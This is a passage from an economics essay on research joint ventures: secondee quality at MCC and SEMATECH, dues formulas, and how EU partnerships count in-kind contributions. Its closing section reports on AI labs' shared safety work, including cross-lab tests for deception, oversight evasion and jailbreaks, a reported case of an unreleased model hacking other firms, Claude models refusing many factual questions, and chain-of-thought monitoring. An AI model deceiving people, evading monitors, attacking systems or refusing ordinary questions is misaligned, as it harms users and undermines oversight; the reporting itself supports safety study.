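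An examiner's citation may still show that A's inventions have become more like B's, which is the overlap Mowery and colleagues set out to measure. But this overlap can grow without any knowledge passing between the firms, because partners in a joint project work on the same problem. If both battery makers start to patent electrolytes, examiners will cite each firm's patents against the other's, even if neither firm has revealed anything useful.

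Researchers can use software to compare the wording of patents instead of relying on citations. This would pick up similar inventions that nobody cited. It would not solve the problem of the joint project, however, since two firms that work on the same electrolyte will describe it in similar words whether or not they learned from each other.

### Knowledge that never reaches a patent

Patents also leave out knowledge that people do not write down. Mowery and colleagues accept this but assume that such tacit knowledge tends to travel with the written kind. Roach and Cohen (2012), in *Lens or Prism?*, compared citations with a survey of companies' research laboratories about their use of public research. Citations reflected the written knowledge that firms had used but seemed to miss more private or contract-based flows, so they can substantially understate how much public research helps firms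 to innovate.

Knowledge in a research joint venture is mostly private and usually passes between partners under a contract, so patent citations probably miss much of it. For example, if one battery maker warns its partner that an additive is corrosive, no patent records the warning. The absence of a rise in citations is therefore only weak evidence that partners are withholding knowledge.

Some of this knowledge moves when people change employers, and researchers can follow inventors from one firm's patents to another's. *Knowing me, knowing you*, a study of inventor mobility and the formation of technology alliances, points to a complication. Suppose a chemist leaves firm B for firm A and then helps arrange an alliance between them. A may start citing B's patents because it hired her, but researchers will attribute the citations to the alliance.

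### Were the partners already close?

The chemist's move is one example of a wider problem, which is that firms do not choose partners at random. Simply comparing allies with other firms can lead us to mistake the reason for an alliance for its result. Comparing the same pair before and after they form an alliance helps, because it removes any difference between pairs that stays constant over time.

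Comparing citation rates before and after an alliance does not remove differences in trend. Suppose A and B were already converging, so that A's citation rate to B rose from 1 to 2 per cent in the five years before their alliance and from 2 to 3 per cent in the five years after. The rate would be higher after the alliance even if the alliance made no difference. Mowery and colleagues had only one period before each alliance and one after, so they could not rule this out. The rise and fall that Schildt and colleagues found is harder to explain by convergence, because converging firms would have no obvious reason to stop.

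### Willing disclosure or leakage

A patent citation doesn't show whether a firm's partner explained an invention willingly or the firm picked it up against the partner's wishes. This matters because the rival views disagree about what partners do willingly. If a firm's citations to its partner rise, the partner may have shared its knowledge as promised or failed to guard its secrets. If they fall, the partners may have divided the work sensibly or withheld their know-how from each other.

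Oxley and Wada come closest to separating knowledge that a partner shares willingly from knowledge that the other takes improperly, by distinguishing technology that the agreement covered from technology that it did not. But a partner can still take more than it should within the agreed field, or receive willing help outside it.

Protecting against leaks can do harm that citations between partners do not show. *Knowledge Behind Firewalls* argues that rivalry among a firm's alliance partners constrains innovation inside the firm. For example, a battery maker that works with two competing carmakers may need to keep its own chemists apart so that neither carmaker's secrets reach the other.

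## Do firms send their best people?

Much of the knowledge that patents don't cover passes between people who work side by side, so a joint laboratory depends heavily on whom its members send. Suppose three battery makers set up a laboratory and each must send one chemist. One firm has three candidates, with abilities of 1, 2 and 5. Each point of ability is worth 1 to the firm if the chemist stays there and 2 to the venture if she goes. The three members split the venture's value equally.

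| Ability of the chemist sent | Value the firm loses at home | Firm's third of what she adds to the venture | Net cost to the firm | Net gain to the three firms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |

The firm does best by sending its weakest chemist, although the members together would gain five times as much from its strongest.

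More generally, let a point of ability be worth h at home and v in a venture with n equal members. Sending a chemist of ability a changes the firm's profit by a × (v/n − h), where v/n is the firm's share of a point's value in the venture. The firm therefore sends its strongest chemist only if v/n exceeds h, and sends the weakest it can if v/n is smaller than h. With three members, a point would have to be worth more than three times as much in the venture as at home for a firm to send its strongest. With 14, the number of companies in SEMATECH in 1989, it would have to be worth more than 14 times as much.

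Each firm gains 5 if all three send their strongest chemists and 1 if all three send their weakest. But a firm that expects the other two to send their strongest can gain 6.33 by sending its weakest.

Learning could change the firm's choice. If a chemist brings back know-how worth more than 0.33 for each point of her ability, the firm does better to send its strongest chemist. The work available at home could also change the choice, because the people a firm can most easily spare are not always its weakest. If the firm has just cancelled its strongest chemist's project, and she would be worth only 3 at home for now, the firm gains 0.33 by sending her.

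### MCC's failed plan to borrow researchers

The founders of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) expected its member companies to lend it researchers for several years, who would then take their ideas back to those companies. According to the magazine Texas Monthly, the plan largely failed because the members would not part with their best researchers. Bob Inman, MCC's first chief executive, recalled that they offered "the ones who could be spared". He said he stalled, rejected candidates and finally hired 90 per cent of the researchers from elsewhere.

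The staffing figures broadly support his account of what he did. *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability* (Cassiman, 1998) quotes a history of MCC by Gibson and Rogers, which reports that about 65 per cent of the researchers came from companies outside the consortium and about 20 per cent from universities and government laboratories. That leaves about 15 per cent from member companies.

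The reason for this mix is less certain, because the evidence comes from the recollections of people who did the hiring. George Black, MCC's first head of human resources, also said that the members nominated too few good enough people, but he was talking about the few posts for programme directors. Cassiman suggests another explanation, that MCC wanted people suited to long-range research, few of whom worked in the industry. An excellent product engineer might have been a poor candidate, and Inman may have been turning away people whose firms had nobody better suited to the work.

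Hiring outsiders helped separate MCC from the companies that paid for it. Werner managed technology transfer for MCC's chip-design software from 1984 to 1990. In *He Built It, But They Didn't Come*, he recalls an "arm's-length relationship" between MCC's researchers and the members' product staff, and says that researchers' own interests often shaped projects more than the members' most pressing problems did. Between 1985 and 1988, for example, 70 per cent of MCC's chip-design programs used LISP, a programming language that no member ever adopted. An engineer on loan from a member might have warned the researchers against it. Rivalry added to the separation, because members were reluctant to describe their problems in detail where competitors might hear.

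MCC's superconductivity programme also lost members quickly, though apparently for a different reason. Anderson reports in *Defections Plague MCC's Superconductivity Venture* that the computer company NCR paid $100,000 to join because it had never researched the subject. Just over a year later, NCR and five other original members had left, and NCR's officials admitted that they had joined too hastily. A firm new to the field presumably had few experts to withhold, so these departures are weak evidence about whom members were willing to send.

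### SEMATECH's assignees

SEMATECH borrowed people on a much larger scale. It called them assignees, and they usually stayed for two years. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) that assignees held 181 management and engineering posts in September 1989, or 51 per cent of the posts in the operating divisions. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991) counted 212 assignees among 336 managers and technical staff, or 63 per cent.

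Fitch, in *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control*, puts the share of people on loan at only about 25 per cent in the mid-1990s, but he counts all of SEMATECH's more than 800 employees. A quarter of 800 is 200, so the number on loan had probably changed little.

Members clearly sent people, but their quality is harder to establish. SEMATECH asked for candidates with five to ten years of relevant experience who ranked in the top 10 to 15 per cent of their field. Its managers interviewed them before deciding where to place them. When GAO examined the files of 20 randomly chosen assignees, ten had at least one "outstanding" rating from an interviewer. Another six had at least one "acceptable" rating but no "outstanding" ones, and the remaining four files contained no ratings. Five of those six had joined while SEMATECH was expanding rapidly in late 1988 and January 1989.

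SEMATECH's employment manager said it had rejected only a handful of applicants. This may mean that members had already screened them well. A senior manager on loan from one member said his company considered seven applicants for every one it sent to an interview. The low number of rejections may also mean that SEMATECH did not keep to its official standard when it had posts to fill.

In 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* reported that members "would not commit their best engineers" and were spending far more on their own development programmes. The article does not name a source for the complaint about engineers.

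That same year, GAO asked executives from seven of the 14 member companies about the quality of the assignees. Five rated it "high" or "very high" for the tasks the assignees had to perform. The other two commented only on their own companies' assignees, whom they rated "high". The executives had an interest in the answer, and even accurate high ratings wouldn't show that the companies had sent their best people.

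Later recollections are also favourable. In the National Research Council's symposium record *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said that the industry had agreed for the first time to put "quality people" into a partnership with government. Intel was a member of the SEMATECH consortium, and Moore had been a strong advocate of it. The economist David Mowery credited SEMATECH with finding innovative ways to get good people from its members.

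The praise and the complaint can both be true. A company with 1,000 engineers could send the one it ranked hundredth, who would still be in its top tenth, and keep 99 better ones. SEMATECH probably got capable people but not the engineers its members valued most. These were still better engineers than the secondee example predicts, and the members' wish to learn from the venture may explain why. Five of the seven executives told GAO that personal contact through assignees was the most effective way to bring technology back to their companies, and a weak engineer would have brought back less.

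### The Japanese laboratories

Two Japanese projects also borrowed their researchers. According to *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, five companies and the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory sent researchers to the joint laboratory of the VLSI project, which developed ways to make denser chips in the late 1970s. The Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which aimed to build computers that could reason, had a central laboratory staffed by researchers on loan from companies.

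Both projects therefore used the method MCC had planned. This is strong evidence that competitors will sometimes lend researchers to a shared laboratory, but it does not show whether these firms sent their best. The VLSI project's success does not show this either, because it could have had many causes other than the secondees' ability.

The type of research may also have mattered. In Japanese projects close to the market, partners divided the work into self-contained parts to protect commercial secrets. The Fifth Generation project did more basic research, which may have made its members more willing to put their people in the same building.

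### What a secondment does to a career

Even if a firm is willing to send its best people, they may not want to go. About 10 per cent of SEMATECH's applicants turned down its offer. Some got a better offer from their own company, and others did not want to move to Texas.

A strong researcher might refuse a secondment partly because it could hurt her chances of promotion, since the managers who decide on promotions would no longer see her work. Suppose a promotion is worth $200,000 to a chemist, and a star has a 60 per cent chance of getting one in the next two years, while an ordinary colleague has a 10 per cent chance. If a secondment halves those chances, it costs the star an expected $60,000 and her colleague only $10,000. A firm that asks for volunteers may therefore get its weaker chemists even if it wants to send its strongest.

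A good job on return could make up for the drawbacks of a secondment. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that the jobs assignees returned to would affect how their colleagues viewed a secondment. The early evidence was encouraging but limited. One senior assignee said that all four people who had returned to his company had moved to what he considered better positions.

GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) provides somewhat better evidence, from interviews with 19 of the 79 assignees who returned to their companies between June 1990 and May 1991. Almost all said they would go again, and 13 thought the experience valuable or very valuable for advancement in their companies. But the 79 do not include anyone who left their company because it offered them a disappointing job to return to. Of the 41 assignees who had left SEMATECH by June 1989, eight had retired or resigned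 from their companies.

A secondee also has to decide whose interests to serve. If her employer alone decides her next job, she has reason to focus on work it can see and use, such as reports on what the other firms are doing. That work may do little for the joint project. One SEMATECH member chose people who had been at the company for about five years, because they knew whom to contact there. Such people are well placed to bring technology back to their employer, but may also feel more loyal to it than to the venture.

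People can be loyal to their employers and still help one another. Carol Davis, on a two-year assignment from IBM, led a SEMATECH group that worked to keep dust and other contamination out of chip factories. She told Fitch that its members "freely contributed their experience, technical information" and current problems. But she was judging her own group, and all the companies gained from cleaner factories.

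Rules on proprietary information, like those in SEMATECH's agreement with its members, can also make a secondment a poor career move for a specialist. If an electrolyte specialist sees a rival's electrolyte work during her secondment, her own firm may keep her off similar projects when she returns, to avoid an accusation of copying.

A case that did not involve secondees shows that the risk of such an accusation is real. According to Texas Monthly, MCC went into business with a small chip company whose co-founder had previously collaborated with another manufacturer, Staktek. A jury found that he had misused information from that collaboration and awarded more than $26 million against MCC, although nobody accused MCC's employees of direct involvement. The parties later settled for an undisclosed sum.

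Finally, the venture or a rival may hire the secondee permanently. Suppose the chance of this is 10 per cent, and losing a chemist for good costs her firm 4 per point of her ability. The cost of sending the strongest chemist then rises from 1.67 to 3.67, but the cost of sending the weakest only from 0.33 to 0.73.

SEMATECH promised not to hire an assignee without her company's agreement, because it feared that members would otherwise withhold their best people. That promise did not stop one member from recruiting another's engineers after they had worked together. It also deprived assignees of a possible employer.

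### Why many owners might attract abler researchers

Cassiman argues that joint laboratories can attract better researchers than their members could hire alone. In his model, researchers value the freedom to choose their own projects. A university can promise them that freedom, but a company cannot, because once it has hired a researcher, it gains by moving her to more profitable work.

To move researchers to more profitable projects, managers must first find out which projects those are, which takes time and money. In a joint laboratory, each owner bears the full cost of its own investigations but gets only a share of the gain, so the owners free-ride on one another's supervision. Researchers therefore expect less interference, and some who would otherwise have stayed at a university accept a job at the laboratory.

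Suppose moving a researcher to a better project is worth $16 million in total to the owners, and finding that project with probability p costs $10 million × p². A single owner would spend enough for an 80 per cent chance. With four owners, each gains $4 million from the change, so together they spend enough for a 20 per cent chance. With ten owners, the chance is 8 per cent.

This matters most for the most able researchers, because owners gain more by redirecting them. Suppose a researcher will accept the job only if the chance of interference is at most 20 per cent. A single firm can recruit her only if redirecting her would be worth no more than $4 million, while four owners can recruit her if it would be worth up to $16 million. In the model, the gain from redirecting her is proportional to the value of her best project to the owners, so the joint laboratory can attract people whose best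 projects are worth four times as much.

MCC's early years fit the argument. About 90 per cent of the researchers who were offered jobs after visiting its headquarters accepted, and annual staff turnover was only 3 per cent in the first five years. By 1986, 46 per cent of its scientists had doctorates. After 1987, the member companies gave their product divisions more control over the research, and turnover rose to 20 per cent. It reached 30 per cent in 1990, as a new chief executive began to evaluate each programme as a separate profit centre. It settled at around 17 per cent after MCC let researchers start companies with technology its members did not want.

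Cassiman's explanation for the first rise is that divisions know more about which projects they can use, so they can interfere more easily. That is plausible, but MCC was also under pressure to cut its budget, and researchers may have left because they feared for their programmes. The change was in who supervised the research, not in how many companies owned MCC, so it tests the claim about many owners only indirectly. We also cannot tell from turnover whether the people who left were abler than those who stayed.

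The argument also applies much better to researchers a laboratory hires than to those it borrows. A secondee still has one employer, which can influence her work by deciding what happens to her when she returns. The freedom that attracted researchers to MCC probably contributed to the distance Werner described. MCC's members may have got better researchers than they could have hired alone, but their research may have been less useful.

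### How a venture might get better people

The simplest remedy is to name the researchers in the contract, as some biotechnology firms did, although this cannot make the researchers share what they know. In the secondee example, a firm would lose 1.67 if it alone promised its strongest chemist. If all three firms name their strongest chemists in the same agreement, each gains 5 instead of 1, so each has reason to sign.

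A right to refuse candidates works even if the partners do not know whom to ask for, but it only sets a minimum. If the laboratory rejects anybody with an ability below 2, the firm will send the chemist with an ability of 2 and keep the one with 5. Refusal can even reward a firm for nominating poor candidates, because the firm loses nothing if it sends nobody but loses 0.33 if it sends its weakest chemist. To get the strongest chemist, the laboratory would have to insist on an ability of 5 and penalize the firm by more than 1.67 for an empty post. Inman could keep rejecting candidates because he had the money to hire other people.

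A guaranteed return addresses the researcher's reluctance to go. Her firm can promise her a job at the same grade or higher, which is easy to verify, but it is harder to guarantee that she will be no worse off than if she had stayed. The firm could also agree to let the laboratory's managers contribute to her appraisal, so that her joint work counts towards promotion and she has less reason to work mainly for her own firm. None of this makes the firm more willing to release her, and keeping a job open may add to its costs.

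The venture can also pay the firm for the person it lends. SEMATECH reimbursed its members for their assignees' salaries. Suppose the three members in the example split the cost of this payment equally. The firm would then prefer to send its strongest chemist if the payment rose by more than 0.5 for each point of ability. Salaries may not rise that steeply, and a firm's own estimate of a chemist's value to the firm would be hard to check.

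Hiring directly avoids that problem, because the researcher decides whether the salary is high enough. Suppose the laboratory can hire an outsider with an ability of 5 for a salary of 5. Each of the three members pays 1.67 and receives 3.33, so they all gain and none has to give up a chemist. But an outsider does not know what the members have already tried, and has no colleagues at a member company waiting for her results. After John McRary became MCC's chief executive in 1994, he said he wanted to return to the original plan of borrowing many people from members, as SEMATECH did.

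SEMATECH used both assignees and permanent staff. Its management aimed to fill half of the technical posts with assignees. It filled most posts in areas such as finance and law with permanent staff, because those jobs had little to do with passing technology to members. By the mid-1990s, many of its permanent employees were people who had once worked for member companies. Such people can bring ability and some knowledge of what members need, but their former employers lose them permanently.

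## Can contributions be counted?

A research joint venture can count the money its members paid and the hours their staff worked, even if it cannot tell whether they sent their best chemists. Before it counts anything, the members have to agree on how much each of them must contribute.

### Dividing the bill

According to GAO, SEMATECH based each member's annual dues on its sales in the previous year, but a maker of electronic equipment could instead pay according to the value of the chips it bought. *No Thanks For Sharing*, an article in Reason magazine, reports that each member paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

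Under this formula, a small firm with sales of $20 million pays the minimum of $1 million, or 5 per cent of its sales. A medium-sized firm with sales of $500 million pays $5 million, or 1 per cent. A very large firm with sales of $5 billion would pay $50 million without the cap, but pays $15 million, or 0.3 per cent. The cap therefore favours the largest firms, and the medium-sized firm pays more than three times as much per dollar of sales as the very large one.

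Suppose these three firms are the only members and need $21 million a year, the amount the formula raises from them. Membership is worth $0.5 million a year to the small firm, $8 million to the medium-sized one and $30 million to the very large one. The table shows what each would pay under four rules, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Small firm | Middling firm | Very large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
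| Equal dues | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Same percentage of sales | 0.1 | 1.9 | 19.0 |
| SEMATECH's formula | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Same percentage of expected benefit | 0.3 | 4.4 | 16.4 |

Equal dues are the simplest rule but also the most likely to drive members away. The small firm will not pay $7 million for a membership worth $0.5 million to it. Once it leaves, the other two owe $10.5 million each, which is more than membership is worth to the medium-sized firm, so it leaves too.

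Dues based on sales keep all three firms in if the rate is low enough. At 1 per cent with no cap, the very large firm would owe $50 million for a benefit of $30 million and would refuse to join. The cap may be unfair to mid-sized firms, but it may also be necessary to get the largest firms to take part.

Dues based on expected benefit look fairest, but only each firm knows what it expects to gain. If the middling firm claims membership is worth $4 million instead of $8 million, its dues fall from $4.4 million to $2.4 million and the others make up the difference. Sales are a cruder guide to what a firm will gain, but they already appear in its accounts.

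SEMATECH's minimum dues kept small firms out. In 1992, GAO interviewed executives of ten chip makers that had not joined, and most said they stayed out mainly because they were relatively small and could not afford $1 million a year. GAO was not sure that lower dues would have brought them in. The president of VLSI Research, which monitors the industry, warned that outsiders would free-ride if they benefited as much as members did, but the ten firms generally reported slight benefits at most. According to Reason, members could buy new equipment developed with SEMATECH's money six to nine months before anyone else.

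None of these rules gives a firm a reason to pay more than it owes. In a consortium of 14 equal members, an extra dollar has to create more than $14 of value to be worth giving. If a government matches contributions dollar for dollar, that figure falls to $7, which helps but leaves most of the problem in place.

SEMATECH's matching funds also had a limit. Congress provided about $100 million a year and required members to cover at least half of the cost. Members had a strong collective reason to raise their first $100 million, because falling short would have lost them public money. Dues beyond that amount brought in no more federal money.

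Counting worked well for these payments. SEMATECH's accountant had to certify how much the members had paid before the government released each instalment. GAO found that by July 1989 members had paid about $143 million and the Defense Department's research agency $142 million. Members had also committed to four years of full funding and had to give two years' notice before leaving, so a firm could not stop paying as soon as it had learned what it wanted.

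Even an exact record of dues does not show what a firm would have spent on research anyway. According to Reason, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that SEMATECH's members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. Irwin and Klenow took this as a sign that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. The cut also means that $100 million in dues did not add $100 million to the industry's research.

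### How a loan of staff becomes a number

Many ventures also accept in-kind contributions, such as staff time, equipment or access to a facility. These are harder to count than cash because somebody has to put a price on them.

The EU's joint undertakings are partnerships in which the EU and industry, sometimes with national governments, pay for research in fields such as clean aviation and computer chips. The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) describes two kinds of in-kind contribution. The first is what private members spend on the undertaking's own projects, minus any public money they receive for them. The second covers "additional activities", which serve the undertaking's general aims but lie outside its budget and its competitions for funding.

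Suppose a battery maker lends a joint project a chemist for six months. She costs the firm €100,000 a year in pay and benefits, so her time is worth €50,000. The firm also lends a test rig that cost €600,000 and should last six years, so half a year's use comes to another €50,000. If the EU reimburses €60,000 of the €100,000 total, the firm has contributed €40,000.

The firm then reports that figure, which enters the undertaking's accounts only after certification and validation. Until then, the auditors list it separately as reported but not validated. The previous programme counted all of a member's project costs, whereas the current ones count only those eligible for EU funding, though members can often count the ineligible costs as additional activities.

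The regulation 2 CFR 200.306 sets out a broadly similar method for American federal grants. If another organisation lends an employee to a project, the grant recipient values her time at her regular rate of pay plus benefits, provided she uses the skills her employer normally pays her for. It can value borrowed equipment at no more than a fair rent. The recipient's records must support these figures.

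Buildings need the same treatment. The University of Texas gave SEMATECH the use of a site and paid for much of the work on it. Because public contributions could not exceed half of the total, SEMATECH's members also planned to match the building's value over time.

Recipients of EU grants often make mistakes in valuing staff time, even though payroll records should make it the easiest contribution to value. The European Court of Auditors found recipients that had miscalculated hourly or daily rates, added overheads that the rate should not have included, or declared subcontractors as staff. These errors were in claims for EU money, but the same costs determine how much a private member can say it contributed. The errors were not serious enough for the auditors to reject any undertaking's payments for 2024.

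The Romanian news agency Agerpres' report on the latest audit, *Auditorii validează finanțele parteneriatelor UE pentru cercetare, dar atrag atenția asupra riscurilor* (2026), says that incorrect staff rates were still a problem in 2025, even though the EU had simplified its rules for reporting costs. At one undertaking, which funds global health research, the auditors found errors in most of the transactions they examined and qualified their opinion on its payments.

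### What members promised and what they delivered

The table compares the minimum contributions that private members are supposed to make under the EU's 2021–2027 programmes with the amounts recorded by the end of 2024. It covers seven of the ten undertakings that have such a target, and the last row gives the total for all ten. The figures are in millions of euros and include cash and both kinds of in-kind contribution.

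| Undertaking | Target | Validated | Reported, not yet validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Hydrogen | 1,015 | 1,438 | 720 |
| Smart Networks and Services | 900 | 339 | 25 |
| Europe's Rail | 615 | 172 | 95 |
| Clean Aviation | 2,400 | 274 | 303 |
| Innovative Health Initiative | 1,200 | 11 | 52 |
| Chips | 2,537 | 4 | 312 |
| EuroHPC (supercomputing) | 900 | 0 | 3 |
| All ten | 11,522 | 2,331 | 1,744 |

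Validated contributions had reached 20 per cent of the total target. Clean Hydrogen accounts for more than 60 per cent of these contributions, and the other nine undertakings had reached only 8.5 per cent of their targets. Much of the shortfall is due to timing, because the programmes started slowly and members can report costs only after incurring them. But Agerpres reports that private contributions to several undertakings were still far below the expected level at the end of 2025.

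The previous programme, Horizon 2020, is a better test because it was almost finished. By the end of 2024, members of its undertakings, including the EU itself, had provided 96 per cent of what they were supposed to, according to the European Court of Auditors. The share varied by kind of contribution. Members other than the EU were supposed to provide €8.1 billion in cash and project work, of which €5.3 billion (65 per cent) had been validated and another €1.5 billion was awaiting validation. For additional activities, members had to provide at least €3.8 billion and reported €5.0 billion.

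Members exceeded their target for additional activities, the contributions that are hardest to check. The European Court of Auditors does not audit these activities, and it warns that they may contribute less to an undertaking's aims because they do not have to compete for funding. Members of the hydrogen undertaking reported more than €1 billion of such activities, against a minimum of €285 million. Some of that may have been valuable work, but some may have been investment the companies would have made anyway.

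A low figure can also mislead, by making companies look like free-riders when the rules limit which contributions count. EuroHPC's private members had contributed only €19.8 million towards their Horizon 2020 target of €420 million, little more than the €18.4 million that Science Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success securing private resources* reported from an earlier audit. The auditors explain that the companies could earn in-kind credit only on innovation grants, which made up about 30 per cent of EuroHPC's grants. They expect the undertaking to also miss its new target of €900 million unless the EU changes the target or the way it finances the projects.

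The EU's system also does little to identify which member fell short. Each undertaking is responsible as a whole for reaching its minimum, so no single company has to answer for the missing money at EuroHPC. A shortfall is easier to trace when only one member owes the contribution. Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic, gave the air traffic undertaking only 70 per cent of the contribution it owed under Horizon 2020, and by the end of 2024 it had provided 16 per cent of its new €500 million target. The European Court of Auditors recommended that the undertaking work with Eurocontrol to increase its contributions and check progress every year.

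Another possibility is to lower the target, which the auditors think may be necessary in some cases, according to Science Business. If members expect this, a target will put little pressure on them. SEMATECH's rule was tougher, because unpaid dues would have held up public money that every member wanted. The other members would have had a reason to chase a late payer, and could have used a formula based on sales to work out exactly how much it owed.

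### List prices and hours

Suppose two firms agree to contribute 100 each to a joint laboratory. The first pays 100 in cash. The second provides computing credits with a list price of 100, which cost it 40 to supply. The accounts show equal contributions, although the second firm has given up 60 less.

The credits may be worth even less to the laboratory. If it had received the money instead, it might have spent only 30 on computing and the rest on chemists. The same credits are therefore worth 100 at list price, 40 at cost and 30 to the laboratory. The model credits that AI labs give the UK AI Biosecurity Lab raise the same question of how to value them.

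A rule based on cost, like the EU's rule for project contributions, should value the credits at 40, but someone would have to examine the supplier's accounts and decide how much of its data centre's cost to charge to the project. A rule based on market prices, like the American one for borrowed equipment, is easier to apply but could value the credits as high as 100 if ordinary customers actually pay that much. The partners could also agree in advance to use the lower of the supplier's cost and the amount the laboratory would have been willing to pay. That would value the credits at 30, and the second firm would still owe 70.

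Conversely, some valuable contributions take little work. The warning about the corrosive additive, for example, might take only an hour to write. Accounts based on cost will record almost nothing for it, so they give a firm no reason to share the know-how its partners need most.

The same thing happens with researchers. Suppose a leading chemist costs her firm €100 an hour and a weak one costs €67. A task takes the leading chemist 100 hours and the weak one 500. The firm gets credit for €10,000 if it sends the leading chemist and €33,500 if it sends the weak one, even though the weak one produces the same result and takes longer. A firm that has to supply a fixed value of staff time can meet its obligation with researchers it can easily spare.

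Better records would not solve this, because the hours and salaries in the example are correct. Pay reflects ability only loosely, and the accounts measure inputs instead of results. Counting results would be better, but no one can tell which firm produced them. The members of the machine-tool consortium rated one another's performance, which comes closer to measuring contributions, but a firm would be unwise to let its rivals' opinions determine how much it pays.

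### Why rough accounts may still be worth keeping

The best defence of rough accounting is that it stops members from contributing nothing. In the earlier numerical example, a consortium of 40 achieves only 5 per cent of the possible surplus when nobody can check effort. If the accounts could force each member to contribute 6, when the efficient contribution is 10, and nobody gave more, it would achieve 84 per cent.

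The accounts can help even when they are badly inflated. Suppose each member records a contribution of 6, but its real effort is only 2.4 because it overprices its inputs and assigns weak staff. The consortium then achieves only 42 per cent of the possible surplus, but this is more than eight times what it would achieve without accounts.

This argument works only if members use the accounts to set a minimum contribution and not to divide the results. Suppose one firm contributes 100 in cash and another contributes credits that have a list price of 200 but cost it 80. If the venture divides its patents in proportion to booked contributions, the second firm gets two-thirds of them despite spending less. The next year, the first firm will also look for something with a high list price to contribute.

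## What rival AI labs have put into shared safety work

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an AI lab lending senior researchers to a laboratory shared with rivals, as SEMATECH's members lent their engineers. The labs have contributed to shared safety work by testing each other's models, writing a paper together, giving money and computing credits, and letting outside evaluators study their systems. Some of these contributions required little from the labs, and others are hard for outsiders to judge.

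### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran their own safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work, and a report published the same day in August (OpenAI, 2025) describes the other half. Each firm's staff stayed in their own building and tested the other firm's models for tendencies such as helping users do harm, flattering users or evading human oversight.

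OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little by granting each other access, because they shared only models that were already on sale. Each firm used the other's models through the public API, the interface that software developers pay to use, and each relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's testing tools did not suit the version of the API that o3-pro required. GPT-5 came out in August, too late for the tests.

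Access was also somewhat unequal. Bowman and colleagues could not run tests that depend on reading the private reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but OpenAI's report quotes several passages of Claude Opus 4's reasoning.

Anthropic's report has eight named authors, several of them well known in the field. It thanks three people at OpenAI for arranging the exercise, including co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. This is some of the best evidence that a lab will put strong researchers on shared safety work, at least if they can stay with their own employer and use their own tools. OpenAI's report lists only "OpenAI" as its author, so outsiders cannot tell who did OpenAI's half of the work.

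Both firms did substantial testing. Anthropic based its main scores on about 1,000 simulated conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI used 13 scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception and ran each one 100 times.

Neither firm seems to have gone easy on the other or on itself. Bowman and colleagues found that, overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were worryingly willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. But they were easier to trick into breaking their safety rules than o3 and o4-mini were, and refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in tests of factual accuracy.

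Outsiders can judge this work fairly well because they can read both reports and repeat some of the tests, since Anthropic has worked to release several of its tools. Exact comparisons between the two firms' models are less reliable, partly because each firm designed its tests around its own models. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the unfamiliar format in about 6 per cent of conversations. OpenAI had written almost all of its deception scenarios to catch its own smaller models.

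It is harder to know what each firm held back. Bowman and colleagues describe their tests as a selection of Anthropic's strongest. A firm could still publish a long and useful report while withholding its most revealing test, perhaps because that test would give away something about how the firm trains its models.

Neither firm reported what the exercise cost, and they describe the effort differently. OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run", although it wanted more standard tools. Bowman and colleagues write that coordinating directly with another developer takes "substantial logistical investment". They expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, and think publishing the tests for anyone to use may be easier to scale.

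The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the two firms had discussed testing each other's models again. According to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a summary of that report by the Korean broadcaster SBS, lawyers had worked on a legally binding contract early in the year. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the firms had concluded the contract before July, when an unreleased OpenAI model hacked other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Both firms declined to comment.

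The proposed terms were no more generous than those of 2025. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, each firm would get API access to the other's commercial models and keep none of the other's data. That would protect both firms from leakage, but each would still be testing models the other already sold.

Cooperation between labs also carries a legal risk. SBS reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried that cooperation between leading labs could break antitrust law. On 12 September he called for the industry to work together on slowing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI expressed support. Eight days later, paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action over his proposal. The suit concerns the pace of development rather than joint testing, but it will probably make labs' lawyers more reluctant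 to approve joint projects.

### A paper with senior authors

In at least one case, the labs' most senior people have contributed their names and some of their time. OpenAI mentions a 2025 paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by researchers from several labs, including itself and Anthropic. It argues that reading a model's chain of thought, or written reasoning, is a useful but fragile way to notice when the model is planning something it should not do. Developers could easily lose this check if they trained models in ways that made the reasoning less honest or less readable.

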